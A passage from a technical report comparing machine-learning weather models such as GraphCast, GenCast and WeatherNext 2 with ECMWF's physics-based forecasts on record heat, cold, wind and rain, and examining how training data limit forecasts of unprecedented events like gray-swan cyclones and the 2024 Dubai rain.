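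GraphCast had an advantage in this test because it started from ERA5 and HRES did not. A second comparison therefore started GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's analysis, which also served as the reference. GraphCast still generally beat HRES, but Pangu-Weather did so mainly on wind records and record low pressure. The second comparison again used the GraphCast version whose fine-tuning data include 2020, so there is little evidence from tests on equal terms that the learned models' forecasts contained more information than HRES's about record heat and cold.

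The differences are also hard to detect at any one place. In 96.9% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, no model was significantly better than all the others for values above the 99th percentile. This figure includes 3.4% in which every learned model was significantly better than HRES, but none was significantly better than all the other learned models.

A follow-up study, with Zhang as a co-author, is a fairer test. It covers 2022, after GraphCast's fine-tuning data end, and compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, all started from the same analysis and scored against it. Biegert and colleagues summarize three results:

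- On the records that occurred, HRES had the smaller errors.
- After recalibration, with all days included, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead.
- On a squared error that counts only the extreme range, HRES came last at longer lead times.

The learned models missed more records, and HRES raised more false alarms. Most of the difference between the rankings came from poor calibration rather than from how well each model separated record cases from the rest. The group is due to present the study in Sydney on 11 or 12 December 2026, at a workshop listed in UCSB's *Can We Trust AI Evaluation?*

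### Learned ensembles and record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles to avoid the problems of single forecasts. They tested forecasts of heat over land throughout 2022 from WeatherNext 2, GenCast (which they call WeatherGen) and the IFS ensemble, all started from ECMWF's operational analyses. They checked the forecasts against the analysis from which HRES starts. They also tested a version of the IFS ensemble corrected statistically using its errors from 2018 and 2019, because many weather services make such corrections before issuing forecasts.

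| | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | IFS, corrected | IFS, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records over raw IFS, 3 days ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Observed records divided by forecast records, 3 days ahead | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records hotter than every member, ½ to 5 days ahead | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

Records occurred about one and a half times as often as the raw IFS ensemble predicted. The last row of the table can mislead, because the corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned ensembles did but forecast records about 40% too often and had a worse Brier score. WeatherNext 2's lead shrinks to about 12% and GenCast's to about 8% when they are compared with the corrected ensemble instead of the raw one.

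The test's reference also favoured the learned ensembles, because Google had fine-tuned both on the same kind of ECMWF analysis. The IFS ensemble also still had a coarser grid than the analysis in 2022, so the gap between it and the learned ensembles may be smaller today.

During the European heatwave of July 2022, for example, London was hotter at noon UTC on 19 July than any member of the IFS ensembles started 36 and 12 hours earlier had predicted. The learned ensembles, especially GenCast, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. However, their forecasts for Brussels were too hot at first.

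The learned ensembles lost much of their lead when scored against ERA5 rather than ECMWF's analysis. They still had better Brier scores than the IFS ensemble for records three and a half days ahead, when the forecasts were for noon UTC, but the IFS ensemble did better three days ahead, when they were for midnight UTC. Most of the loss came from records that appear in ECMWF's analysis but not in ERA5. The learned ensembles gave these cases high probabilities, which count as hits against the analysis and as false alarms against ERA5. An older GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 but had the worst results of all the models when scored against the analysis.

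Weather stations can help settle the matter. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 of them and defined records from each station's own history.

| | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over IFS, 3 days ahead (midnight UTC) | 10% | 7% |
| Improvement over IFS, 3½ days ahead (noon UTC) | 19% | 16% |

At weather stations, 50–52% of heat records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. The learned models' lead is smaller at stations than against the analysis, but it is perhaps the best evidence in the dispute, because neither model trained directly on station data. This evidence covers only heat records from one year.

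### Beyond the old record in heat, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested forecasts for 2022, but included cold and wind records and looked at lead times up to ten days. Their learned ensembles were WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast, and two research models called ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They defined an event's depth as how far it went beyond the old record, divided by the local year-to-year standard deviation. If the hottest July temperature at a place has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, an event at depth 2 is 3 °C above the old record.

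The table shows how much the learned ensembles improved the threshold-weighted CRPS over the IFS ensemble, with ERA5 as the reference.

| | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record as threshold, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 34–41% | 16–19% for three models, −29% for small GenCast |
| Old record as threshold, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 9–17% | Better for three models, worse for small GenCast |
| Depth 2 as threshold, 2 days ahead | 55–62% | 20–42% | Better for three models, −37% for small GenCast |
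| Cases beyond depth 2 | 28 | 203 | 200 |

WeatherNext 2's largest gains over the IFS ensemble were for extreme heat, but these gains are also the least certain. Only 28 of about 4.8 million cases went beyond depth 2, and some of the 28 are probably neighbouring cells in the same heatwave. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's. Its overall score was better because of the other cases, since the IFS ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Part of this excess may reflect a difference between the IFS's usual temperatures and those in ERA5, which supplied the old records.

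The gains on cold records are more convincing. Beyond depth 2, all four learned ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble on the events themselves. WeatherNext 2's average score on them was 0.38 °C, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 °C. For wind, the learned ensembles' advantage shrank for larger records and longer lead times. At depth 2 and ten days ahead, only ArchesWeatherGen still had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than the IFS ensemble.

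When forecasts were scored against ECMWF's analysis, the three ensembles that start from ERA5 mostly lost their lead for heat at the old record, though they tended to regain it for heat further above the record. WeatherNext 2, which starts from ECMWF's analysis, did better in this test, so its lead over the other machine-learning ensembles is weak evidence that its design is better.

### How much the two references disagree

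ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis often differ on whether a record was broken. The counts for 2020 come from Van Velthoven and colleagues. Those for 2022 come from Wessel and colleagues, who used a much finer grid and so counted many more cases.

| Records over land | In ERA5 | In ECMWF's analysis | In both | Share of ERA5's records found in the analysis | Share of the analysis's records found in ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
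| Heat, 2020 | 7,754 | 4,102 | 2,548 | 33% | 62% |
| Cold, 2020 | 1,084 | 1,214 | 565 | 52% | 47% |
| Wind, 2020 | 2,676 | 5,096 | 1,902 | 71% | 37% |
| Heat, 2022 | 622,799 | 795,818 | 317,268 | 51% | 40% |

Wessel and colleagues note that many of the unmatched records fall on similar days or in nearby cells, so the two datasets agree better on heatwaves than on individual cases.

Some of the disagreement comes from systematic differences between the analysis and ERA5 rather than from unusual weather. The analysis comes from a newer version of the IFS with a finer grid, so its typical temperatures and winds differ slightly from ERA5's, but all four studies took the old records from ERA5. Suppose the analysis always has 1 m/s more wind than ERA5 on a certain ridge. A storm that only equals the old record will then count as a new record in the analysis. Such offsets may be the main reason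 Zhang and colleagues counted more than six times as many wind records in the analysis as in ERA5. HRES has the same offsets as its analysis, so it can forecast many of these apparent records without predicting anything unprecedented.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how the dataset used to measure error affects the ranking of the single forecasts from 2020, keeping the cases fixed. The table gives the RMSE of two-day-ahead forecasts for records that occurred in ERA5.

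| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against analysis | Cold, against ERA5 | Cold, against analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 2.51 °C | 1.25 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 2.00 °C | 1.69 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 2.26 °C | 1.70 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
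| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.91 °C | 1.69 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

When every model is scored against HRES's own analysis instead of ERA5, HRES moves from last place to first on heat and cold. On heat, its error falls by more than half, while the learned models' errors barely change. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison in effect measures HRES's error against the analysis and the learned models' errors against ERA5. For heat, this gives nearly the same gap between HRES and the learned models as scoring them all against the analysis. The mixed references therefore matter less than how much closer HRES is to its own analysis than to ERA5.

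The check on forecast records has the same weakness, because its result depends on which dataset the forecasts are compared with. In the 1,716 cases where HRES and GraphCast both forecast record heat, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 °C, versus 1.31 °C for HRES), but HRES had the smaller error against the analysis (0.90 °C, versus 1.09 °C for GraphCast).

For wind, HRES had the smallest error against both ERA5 and the analysis, including in forecasts made five and ten days ahead. The result is less clear when the comparison includes only cases where HRES and a learned model both forecast a wind record. In those cases, the learned model had the smaller error against ERA5, but the results against the analysis were mixed.

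None of the four studies checked the single forecasts of records against weather stations, so the ranking for heat and cold remains open.

### Is HRES ahead only because it is not an average?

Wessel and colleagues argue that many of the reported weaknesses of learned models come from comparing their averaged forecasts with a single run of a physics-based model. They are partly right, because averaging explains why the learned models forecast too few records, especially at long lead times. In 2020, FuXi's forecasts passed the old heat record in 4,616 cases two days ahead but in only 1,158 ten days ahead. For wind records, the number of cases fell from 1,096 to 38. HRES's numbers changed little.

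But averaging does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. Let μ be the ideal mean forecast, Y the outcome, and X a single run drawn at random from the outcomes that were possible when the forecast began. Whether X lands above or below μ is a matter of chance and has no connection with what then happens. Over any group of cases chosen by their outcome, X and μ therefore have the same average, and

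mean (X − Y)² = mean (μ − Y)² + mean (X − μ)².

The last term is never negative, so a single run falls as far short of the records on average as the ideal mean does, and its RMSE is equal or higher. This holds for any distribution of the weather, not only the normal distributions in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues also found that HRES's advantage shrank at longer lead times. If averaging were the cause, the advantage should have grown, because there is more uncertainty to average over.

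HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, or the learned models must have performed worse than the ideal mean. The best-supported explanation for HRES's lead on heat and cold is its similarity to the analysis. The two share some of the IFS's errors and should resemble each other most in the first days of a forecast, when HRES's lead was largest.

HRES may also score better because it forecasts too much heat, which helps when only extremes are scored. Two days ahead in 2020, it forecast 5,489 heat records, a third more than its own analysis contained. A similar bias may explain why HRES was hotter than the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80% of record cases in 2022. Across ordinary and extreme days together, temperatures were above every IFS member far more often than below every member, which suggests that the ensemble was too cool.

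For wind, HRES benefits from a finer grid. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also underestimate wind speed when the wind's direction is uncertain, as explained earlier. Their forecasts therefore fall below the ideal mean speed, and this alone could let HRES beat them on record winds.

Some of the shortfall could still come from a real difficulty with unprecedented weather. The main evidence is that the shortfall grows with the size of the record. Selecting cases by their outcome makes the shortfall grow somewhat even for an ideal forecast, but the rate of growth can help separate the two explanations. In the earlier example, where nine tenths of the variance was predictable, the ideal forecast fell 0.1 °C further short for each extra degree of heat. A forecast that could never exceed the old record would fall a full degree further short. In Zhang and colleagues' plots for two days ahead, the shortfall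 reaches several degrees for the largest heat records, an increase that looks too steep for selection alone to explain. However, the largest records may come mainly from places where the weather is hard to predict or ERA5 is wrong, and either would make the curve steeper.

The learned models can forecast heat above the old local record. In forecasts made two days ahead for 2020, each of the three models predicted between 3,888 and 4,728 cases of heat above the ERA5 record for that place and month from 1979 to 2019. Between 68% and 74% of these forecasts came true when checked against ERA5, and between 35% and 40% when checked against the analysis. The models may still underestimate the most extreme records.

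### Three record-breaking events

**The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021** broke local records by up to 5 °C. In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024), Pasche and colleagues compared the physics-based model HRES with two learned models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The learned models were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but did worse over the whole region and period. At short lead times, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models, unlike in ordinary summers, and the researchers take this as a sign that the learned models extrapolate poorly. Averaging over possible outcomes is an unlikely cause of the learned models' larger errors, because little uncertainty remains so close to the event. However, HRES did worse than the learned models at forecasting the sharp fall in temperature after the peak.

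AIFS, as mentioned earlier, beat HRES on this heatwave's highest temperature, but its training data may have included the event.

During a 2023 heatwave in northern China, a learned ensemble called GenEPS gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble, although the mean forecasts of both were too cool in the northeast. During another heatwave that year, in Bangladesh, learned models underestimated the highest levels of danger from humid heat. None of them forecast humidity near the ground, so the researchers had to use a substitute. The underestimates may therefore be due more to missing variables than to difficulty forecasting record-breaking heat.

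**The High Plains cold front of December 2022** lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours in parts of the central United States. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models made the temperature change far too gradual. High-resolution physics-based forecasts produced a sharp front, though still weaker than the real one. A simulation with a 600 m grid further improved the front's structure but still moved it too slowly.

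Averaging over possible outcomes would produce a gradual change. Suppose a front will lower the temperature by 20 °C and is equally likely to arrive at 6, 7 or 8 pm. The mean forecast falls by about 7 °C at each of these times, although the real temperature falls all at once. A 28 km grid and six-hour steps also blur the front. Schumacher and colleagues, whose study Messori and colleagues discuss, suggest that the learned models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, the models' dependence on past weather helped them forecast the timing of a record event but may have worsened their forecast of its strength.

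**The Henan rain of July 2021** broke China's national record for rain in one hour. GraphCast and FuXi both captured the large-scale causes, including Typhoon In-Fa and the flow of moist air into the region. GraphCast predicted the rain's location better than HRES did and, in forecasts made a few days ahead, also better predicted how the rain developed over time. But GraphCast underestimated the total rainfall, even in forecasts started at the onset of the event, and HRES was closer to the actual amount.

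This may help explain how GraphCast scored best on record rain in the test by Biegert and colleagues. Recalibration can correct amounts that are consistently too low, as long as heavier forecasts tend to come before heavier rain. Zhang and colleagues left rain out of their study because ERA5's rain data have large regional biases. Biegert and colleagues used those data as their reference, so their result for record rain is less certain than their results for temperature. In Henan, the raw GraphCast forecast would have given a better idea of where the rain would fall, while the raw HRES forecast would have given a better idea of how much.

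## How far does past weather limit a learned model?

Learned models can forecast weather far beyond a place's own record if their training data includes events of that kind and strength from elsewhere. When researchers removed all such examples, the model they tested fell well short. The average climate of the training years matters less for forecasts a few days ahead; in tests of older models, it shifted average forecast temperatures by tenths of a degree.

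The comparisons on record-breaking events could not separate the limit set by past weather from the effects of smoothing and differences between datasets. Experiments that change the training data or the starting climate give more direct evidence. Past weather influences a learned model through the range of events in its training data, the average climate of the training years, and the physics-based model used to produce the reanalysis.

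### The old physics-based model behind the training data

ERA5 comes from Cycle 41r2, a 2016 version of the IFS. Because ERA5's rain comes mostly from that model, it largely reflects the 2016 rules for clouds and rain. If those rules turn a typical cloudburst of 80 mm into 50 mm spread over a wider area, a network trained on ERA5 learns to forecast 50 mm.

ERA5 and rain gauges give different totals for the rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. ERA5 has 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km by 100 km box around the city, and more than 100 mm in a few spots. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 144 mm at Dubai Airport and a national record of 259.5 mm in 24 hours. The gap is not simply ERA5's error, because a rain gauge measures one point and the periods differ. But training a model only on ERA5 leaves out the gauge values.

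Later improvements to the IFS do not change ERA5. Developers can fine-tune a model on recent ECMWF analyses, which come from newer versions of the IFS, or on satellite-based rain data. Fine-tuning doesn't always remove the effect of the initial training, as WeatherNext 2's weak cyclones showed.

A learned model may imitate the IFS better than it forecasts the real atmosphere. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) started an early version of AIFS from an IFS-based simulation of the year 2049. Over the first two days, its errors were smaller than when it forecast the real weather of 2023, and they suspect this is because it was trained on IFS data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) argues that physics-based models are still needed, but in a different role. If they got worse, so would the training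 data, starting states and benchmarks used for learned models.

### Cyclones stronger than any in training

The clearest test of how the training range limits a model is the cyclone experiment mentioned at the start of the report. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015 for their paper *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

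The study measured a storm's strength by its central pressure in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. ERA5 makes cyclones too weak, so in its data 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 and 970 hPa to Category 5.

| Training data | What the group removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random 25% of samples, but no strong cyclones | About as good as Full |
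| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Far too weak, hardly ever below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | Samples with such storms in that basin | Below 970 hPa for many western Pacific storms |
| None in the North Atlantic | Samples with such storms in that basin | Below 970 hPa for many North Atlantic storms |

They trained five networks on each dataset, each with different random starting weights. They then ran each network on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states per storm, which makes 5,100 forecasts per dataset.

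For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full and random versions went below 970 hPa, about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones weakened the hurricane at first and then slowly strengthened it, but none went below 980 hPa. When the researchers started this version after a storm had already deepened past 988 hPa, it again weakened the storm, back towards pressures in its training data. Across all 20 storms, a few of this version's runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

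The random version rules out the simplest explanation, a smaller training set. A lack of low pressure values alone does not explain the failure either, because the training data still contained winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. Unlike tropical cyclones, those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their winds are related differently to their pressure, so the network could not use them to learn how a tropical cyclone deepens.

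This version of the model did go slightly beyond its training range. Its forecast reached about 980 hPa, which is 8 hPa below the strongest tropical storm in its training data, but a Category 5 storm would have had to be at least 18 hPa below. A forecaster would still have seen a Category 3 storm in the forecast, with no sign that anything was wrong. The usual checks would not have helped, because this version was as good as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms.

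The two versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one basin did much better there than the version trained without any strong cyclones. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the version without strong cyclones from that basin was about as good as the full one. It had still lost many examples, since the western Pacific accounts for about half of the samples removed when strong cyclones are left out everywhere. The network evidently applied what it learned in other oceans, even though location is implicit in its inputs and could have kept that learning specific to one ocean.

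Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an old model that produces a single forecast, and the gap between Category 2 and Category 5 is large. They expect the result to hold for other learned models because these learn in much the same way. Real training sets also include Category 5 storms, and newer models do well on storms within that range. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 and the fine-tuned GenCast led the physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than over the whole globe. The experiment suggests that learned models may still forecast poorly when a storm is stronger than any in their training data.

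StormGen, a model that generates realistic rainstorms instead of forecasting real ones, has done better in a similar test. Its developers withheld the most extreme storms from training, and it still produced many storms in the excluded range (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the cyclone result, because generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than predicting that a particular storm will become extreme. But it suggests that the training range isn't a hard limit for every network.

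### Dubai and learning from other regions

The 2024 Dubai rain was unprecedented for the region, though other parts of the world had seen comparable rain. According to ERA5, 60 mm fell in 12 hours, while the highest 12-hour amount for the same area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three learned models forecast the event. The 2026 version is titled *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*.

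| Forecast | Peak 12-hour rain around Dubai |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm |
| AIFS, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | Over 40 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

Over the whole event, GraphCast's five-day forecast of the rain was about 10% too low and AIFS's about 15%. ECMWF had found that its physics-based model also forecast the rain quite accurately, so the case shows that learned models can forecast such an event well, but not that they do so better than physics-based models.

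A model could forecast such an event correctly in two ways. One is extrapolation, in which it learns from weaker rain around Dubai and extends the pattern to amounts absent from its training data. The other is translocation, in which it learns from equally strong or stronger storms of the same type in other regions and applies what it learned to Dubai.

To see whether translocation was possible, the group searched the training data between 20° and 50° north for winter storms like the one over Dubai, excluding rain from tropical cyclones. They found many with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The northward flow of moisture was also new for Dubai but not for the wider region. Dubai had experienced wind and humidity about as high before, but never at the same time.

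They then computed how much the rain forecast for Dubai changes when each input value changes slightly:

influence of place x = ∂(rain at Dubai) / ∂(input at x)

In GraphCast, inputs from almost the entire globe had some influence on the six-hour forecast. In AIFS, the influential inputs lay along a band of latitude from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. No weather system travels that far in six hours, so the networks can use inputs from distant places.

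That is only weak support for translocation, as the group partly concedes. A model can use distant inputs in a forecast without having learned from distant storms. GraphCast also applies the same weights everywhere, so it could transfer what it learned in one region to another even if it only looked at nearby points. A better test is to change the training data. The group did this by fine-tuning, and reports results that suggest translocation, with no sign of extrapolation. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have taken too many resources.

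The same study shows that a model can underpredict heavy rain even after training on heavier storms. The researchers picked the five heaviest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, which had 90–100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast had trained on storms with more rain than that, yet its five-day forecasts reached only 30–60 mm. The forecaster's dilemma explains part of this shortfall, and smoothing probably explains much of the rest. FuXi's two forecasts for Dubai support the smoothing explanation, because the one-day forecast went well above the old regional maximum and the five-day forecast did not, whereas a strict limit at 33 mm would have held back both.

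A regional record is therefore a poor guide to whether an event is unlike anything in a learned model's training data. Rain of 60 mm in 12 hours was extraordinary for Dubai but fairly ordinary among the winter storms in the training data. Learning from other regions could be most useful where weather observations cover only a short period, as in much of Africa. But this depends on the events having the same causes, and it failed in the cyclone experiment, where they did not.

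### The average climate of the training years

A model trained on data from 1979–2017 has learned from a climate centred on about 1998. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025), Landsberg and Barnes tested whether this makes forecasts for today's climate too cold. They compared winter forecasts from Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet V2 with ERA5 for December 2020 to February 2025, over all land except Greenland and Antarctica. FourCastNet V2 is a later design than the one in the cyclone experiment.

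| Average error | FourCastNet V2 | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| All temperatures, 2 days ahead | −0.35 °C | −0.26 °C |
| All temperatures, 9 days ahead | −0.45 °C | −0.07 °C |
| Hottest 10%, 9 days ahead | −0.91 °C | −0.34 °C |
| Coldest 10%, 9 days ahead | About 0 °C | +0.12 °C |

They also looked for the five-year period in ERA5 that each set of forecasts resembled most. That period was on average 15–20 years in the past, and more than 20 years in the past for the eastern United States.

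The forecasts do have a cold bias, but expressing it as a number of years behind probably overstates it. Where a forecast is too cold, an earlier and cooler period fits it best. Where it is too warm, ERA5 has no later period to match it with, so errors in both directions make the average match look older. Pangu-Weather's nine-day forecasts, for example, had an average error of only −0.07 °C, partly because they were not too cold over Asia, yet they also appeared to be 15–20 years behind. The forecasts also started from the American analysis rather than ERA5, and any difference between the two would show up as a bias, especially two days ahead.

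Landsberg and Barnes link the larger error on the hottest days to a shortage of modern heat in the training data. Smoothing is a simpler explanation. Suppose FourCastNet V2's forecasts were 0.45 °C too cold on all days, and smoothing also made them 0.45 °C cooler on the hottest days and 0.45 °C warmer on the coldest. They would then be 0.9 °C too cold on the hottest days and about right on the coldest, which almost exactly matches the errors in the table.

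Rackow and colleagues tested models in colder and warmer climates by running a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The 1955 forecasts started from ERA5, in a climate about 1.4 °C colder than 2023. The 2049 forecasts started from a climate simulation about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. The table gives the drift in global average temperature over the ten days.

| Starting year | AIFS (early version) | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
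|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | +0.3 °C | +0.3 °C | −0.3 °C |
| 2023 | About 0 °C | About 0 °C | −0.3 °C |
| 2049 | −0.4 °C | About 0 °C | −0.7 °C |

AIFS drifted towards the climate of its training years, warming in a colder climate and cooling by 0.4 °C in a warmer one. Pangu-Weather cools by about 0.3 °C in any climate, and it cooled by a further 0.4 °C in the warmer one. In ten days, this 0.4 °C of cooling removed roughly a quarter of the warming between 2023 and 2049. GraphCast only looks unaffected because it cooled over land and warmed over the tropical oceans by similar amounts.

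Even so, the models remained skilful in all three climates. Their RMSE for 2049 was close to that for 2023, although it was higher for 1955. Each forecast starts from that day's actual temperatures, which already reflect the warmer climate, so the drift has only a few days to build up. At AIFS's rate of drift, a three-day forecast in the 2049 climate would be about 0.1 °C too cold on average, far less than its ordinary errors.

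The drift is larger than this average in some places. All three models' forecasts cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice. None of the models receives sea ice as an input, so they forecast temperatures as if the ice were still there. Rackow and colleagues suggest that the lack of soil moisture as an input may have a similar effect over land.

Some learned models lose a warming signal much faster. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes a test in which several learned models simulated the atmospheric river that struck California's Oroville Dam in 2017 as if it had occurred in a warmer climate, with a physics-based model as the reference. Two of the learned models, both FourCastNet designs, lost almost the entire effect of the warmer climate within 24 hours.

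All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, but the results for 2023 suggest that newer training data help. AIFS and GraphCast, fine-tuned on data up to 2020 and 2021, had almost no average bias that year.

### Can a huge learned ensemble show heat that has not happened yet?

If past weather severely limited learned models, they should rarely produce temperatures higher than any observed. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) generated a 7,424-member ensemble for every day from June to August 2023. They used 29 networks of the same design as FourCastNet V2, each trained separately on ERA5 up to 2016. For each member, they took the summer's highest temperature at each place from forecasts made ten days ahead, and did the same with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble.

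The huge ensemble's extremes went well beyond the temperatures that occurred. This is partly expected, because an ensemble contains many simulated versions of a summer that happened only once. Even the 50-member physics-based ensemble had a higher maximum than ERA5 over 94% of land.

The researchers therefore tried to remove the effect of ensemble size. They fitted an extreme-value distribution to the 50 physics-based maxima at each place and used it to estimate the 99.9th percentile, the level that one member in a thousand would exceed. On 30.6% of land, the huge ensemble's own 99.9th percentile was clearly higher than this estimate, typically by 1–3 °C. The two differed most in Greenland, northern and eastern Russia, Alaska, eastern China and northern Africa.

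But the learned model is not generally hotter. When the group cut the learned ensemble to 58 members, the physics-based ensemble had the higher maximum over 66% of land. Most of the difference was a shift in the average, and after the group removed that shift, the two ensembles were statistically indistinguishable over 97% of the globe. Extrapolating from the 58 learned members also gave values below those of the full learned ensemble over 65% of land, so some of the apparent extra heat reflects the difficulty of estimating a one-in-a-thousand value from so few members.

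It is harder to say whether such temperatures could really have occurred. Risser and colleagues point out that the huge ensemble missed only 0.6% of the observed heat extremes, while the physics-based one missed 5.8%. Ensemble size also explains much of this difference. The real temperature would be hotter than every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble about once in 51 cases, but hotter than every member of a perfect 7,424-member ensemble only once in 7,425. Compared with a perfect ensemble of the same size, the physics-based ensemble missed at most three times as many extremes, and the huge ensemble at least twenty times as many.

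The reliable index of extreme weather mentioned earlier is better evidence of realism, as is the match between the ensemble's spread and its typical error. Station records from Greenland also support the high temperatures the ensemble produced in the far north. But the networks receive no information about dry soil or about melting ice, which holds temperatures down, so the most extreme values over Greenland and in dry regions are somewhat suspect.

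The results also do not show that the model can go beyond its training data, and the group says that the study was not designed to test this. They compared the ensemble with the summer of 2023, not with the hottest temperatures since 1979. A value can exceed everything that happened in one summer and still lie within the range of 38 years of training data. The huge ensemble is still useful because it shows rare outcomes that a 50-member ensemble is too small to contain.

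### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Most remedies for the limits of past data are still proposals. One is to train models on simulations of warmer climates, which Messori and colleagues describe as largely untested for forecasting weather outside the historical record.

The best-supported remedy is to train on strong examples from other regions, which the cyclone experiment in effect tested with real storms. The version trained without strong cyclones failed, but versions trained with strong cyclones from other basins regained much of the skill. Simulated storms might also work, but they would have to be realistic and fit into a realistic global weather map.

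In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) create such storms by adjusting the starting state of a weather model until the event they want appears. The model is differentiable, so they can calculate how each small change in the starting state affects the outcome. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. After small changes to its starting state, the simulated storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and reached a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method also worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using the simulated storms as training data, but have not yet shown that training on them improves a forecast model.

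Rare-event sampling reaches the same goal with many simulations. Researchers run a physics-based model repeatedly, stop the runs heading for ordinary weather, and make slightly altered copies of those heading for an extreme. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a physics-based climate model called PlaSim with a fast learned model. Sun and colleagues propose using a learned model to guess early which runs are worth copying, and adding the resulting extremes to the training data. This would make learned models depend even more on physics-based ones, because the new extremes would contain the errors of the model that produced them.

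Other ideas have given weaker results or have clear limits:

- Giving more weight to rare events in training can help with extremes that are in the data. It can't help with events that are missing from it.
- Forcing the network to obey physical laws may not be enough. In the cyclone experiment, the networks broke the normal balance between wind and pressure near the storm's centre whether or not they had trained on strong cyclones, so this fault does not explain why only one version failed.
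- Adding carbon dioxide as an input did not remove the cold bias. Landsberg and Barnes tested ACE2, a learned climate model that has this input, on the years 1996–2010, which its developers had left out of training. It was 0.35 °C too cold over land in winter, with temperatures like those of 15–20 years earlier.
- Diffusion models such as GenCast reduce smoothing, which should help with extremes like the heaviest winter storms, where the training data already hold stronger examples.

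## How do physics-based models represent clouds and albedo?

Physics-based models represent clouds with approximate rules, because clouds form on scales far smaller than a grid box. Similar rules set the albedo, the share of incoming sunlight that a surface reflects. Clouds and albedo both affect how much energy the ground absorbs, and so how hot a dry field gets or how fast snow melts. An earlier version of ECMWF's rule for storms underestimated heavy rain, which is the clearest published case of such a rule making forecasts of extremes worse.

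### What is too small for the grid

A grid box in the IFS covers about 81 square kilometres and has one temperature, one humidity and one wind at each level. Cloud droplets and ice crystals grow at scales of micrometres and about one second, while the whole cloud changes at scales of kilometres and about 15 minutes (Madeleine, 2024, *Model physics part II*).

A thunderstorm's updraught is often only a kilometre or two wide, so averaging over a grid box hides it. If air rises at 10 m/s in 2% of the box and sinks at 0.2 m/s everywhere else, the average vertical wind is almost zero, even during a violent storm. Averaging hides patches of snow in the same way. Models also represent features a few boxes wide poorly. For example, according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the IFS uses an approximate rule for the drag from hills up to about four grid spacings (more than 30 km) across.

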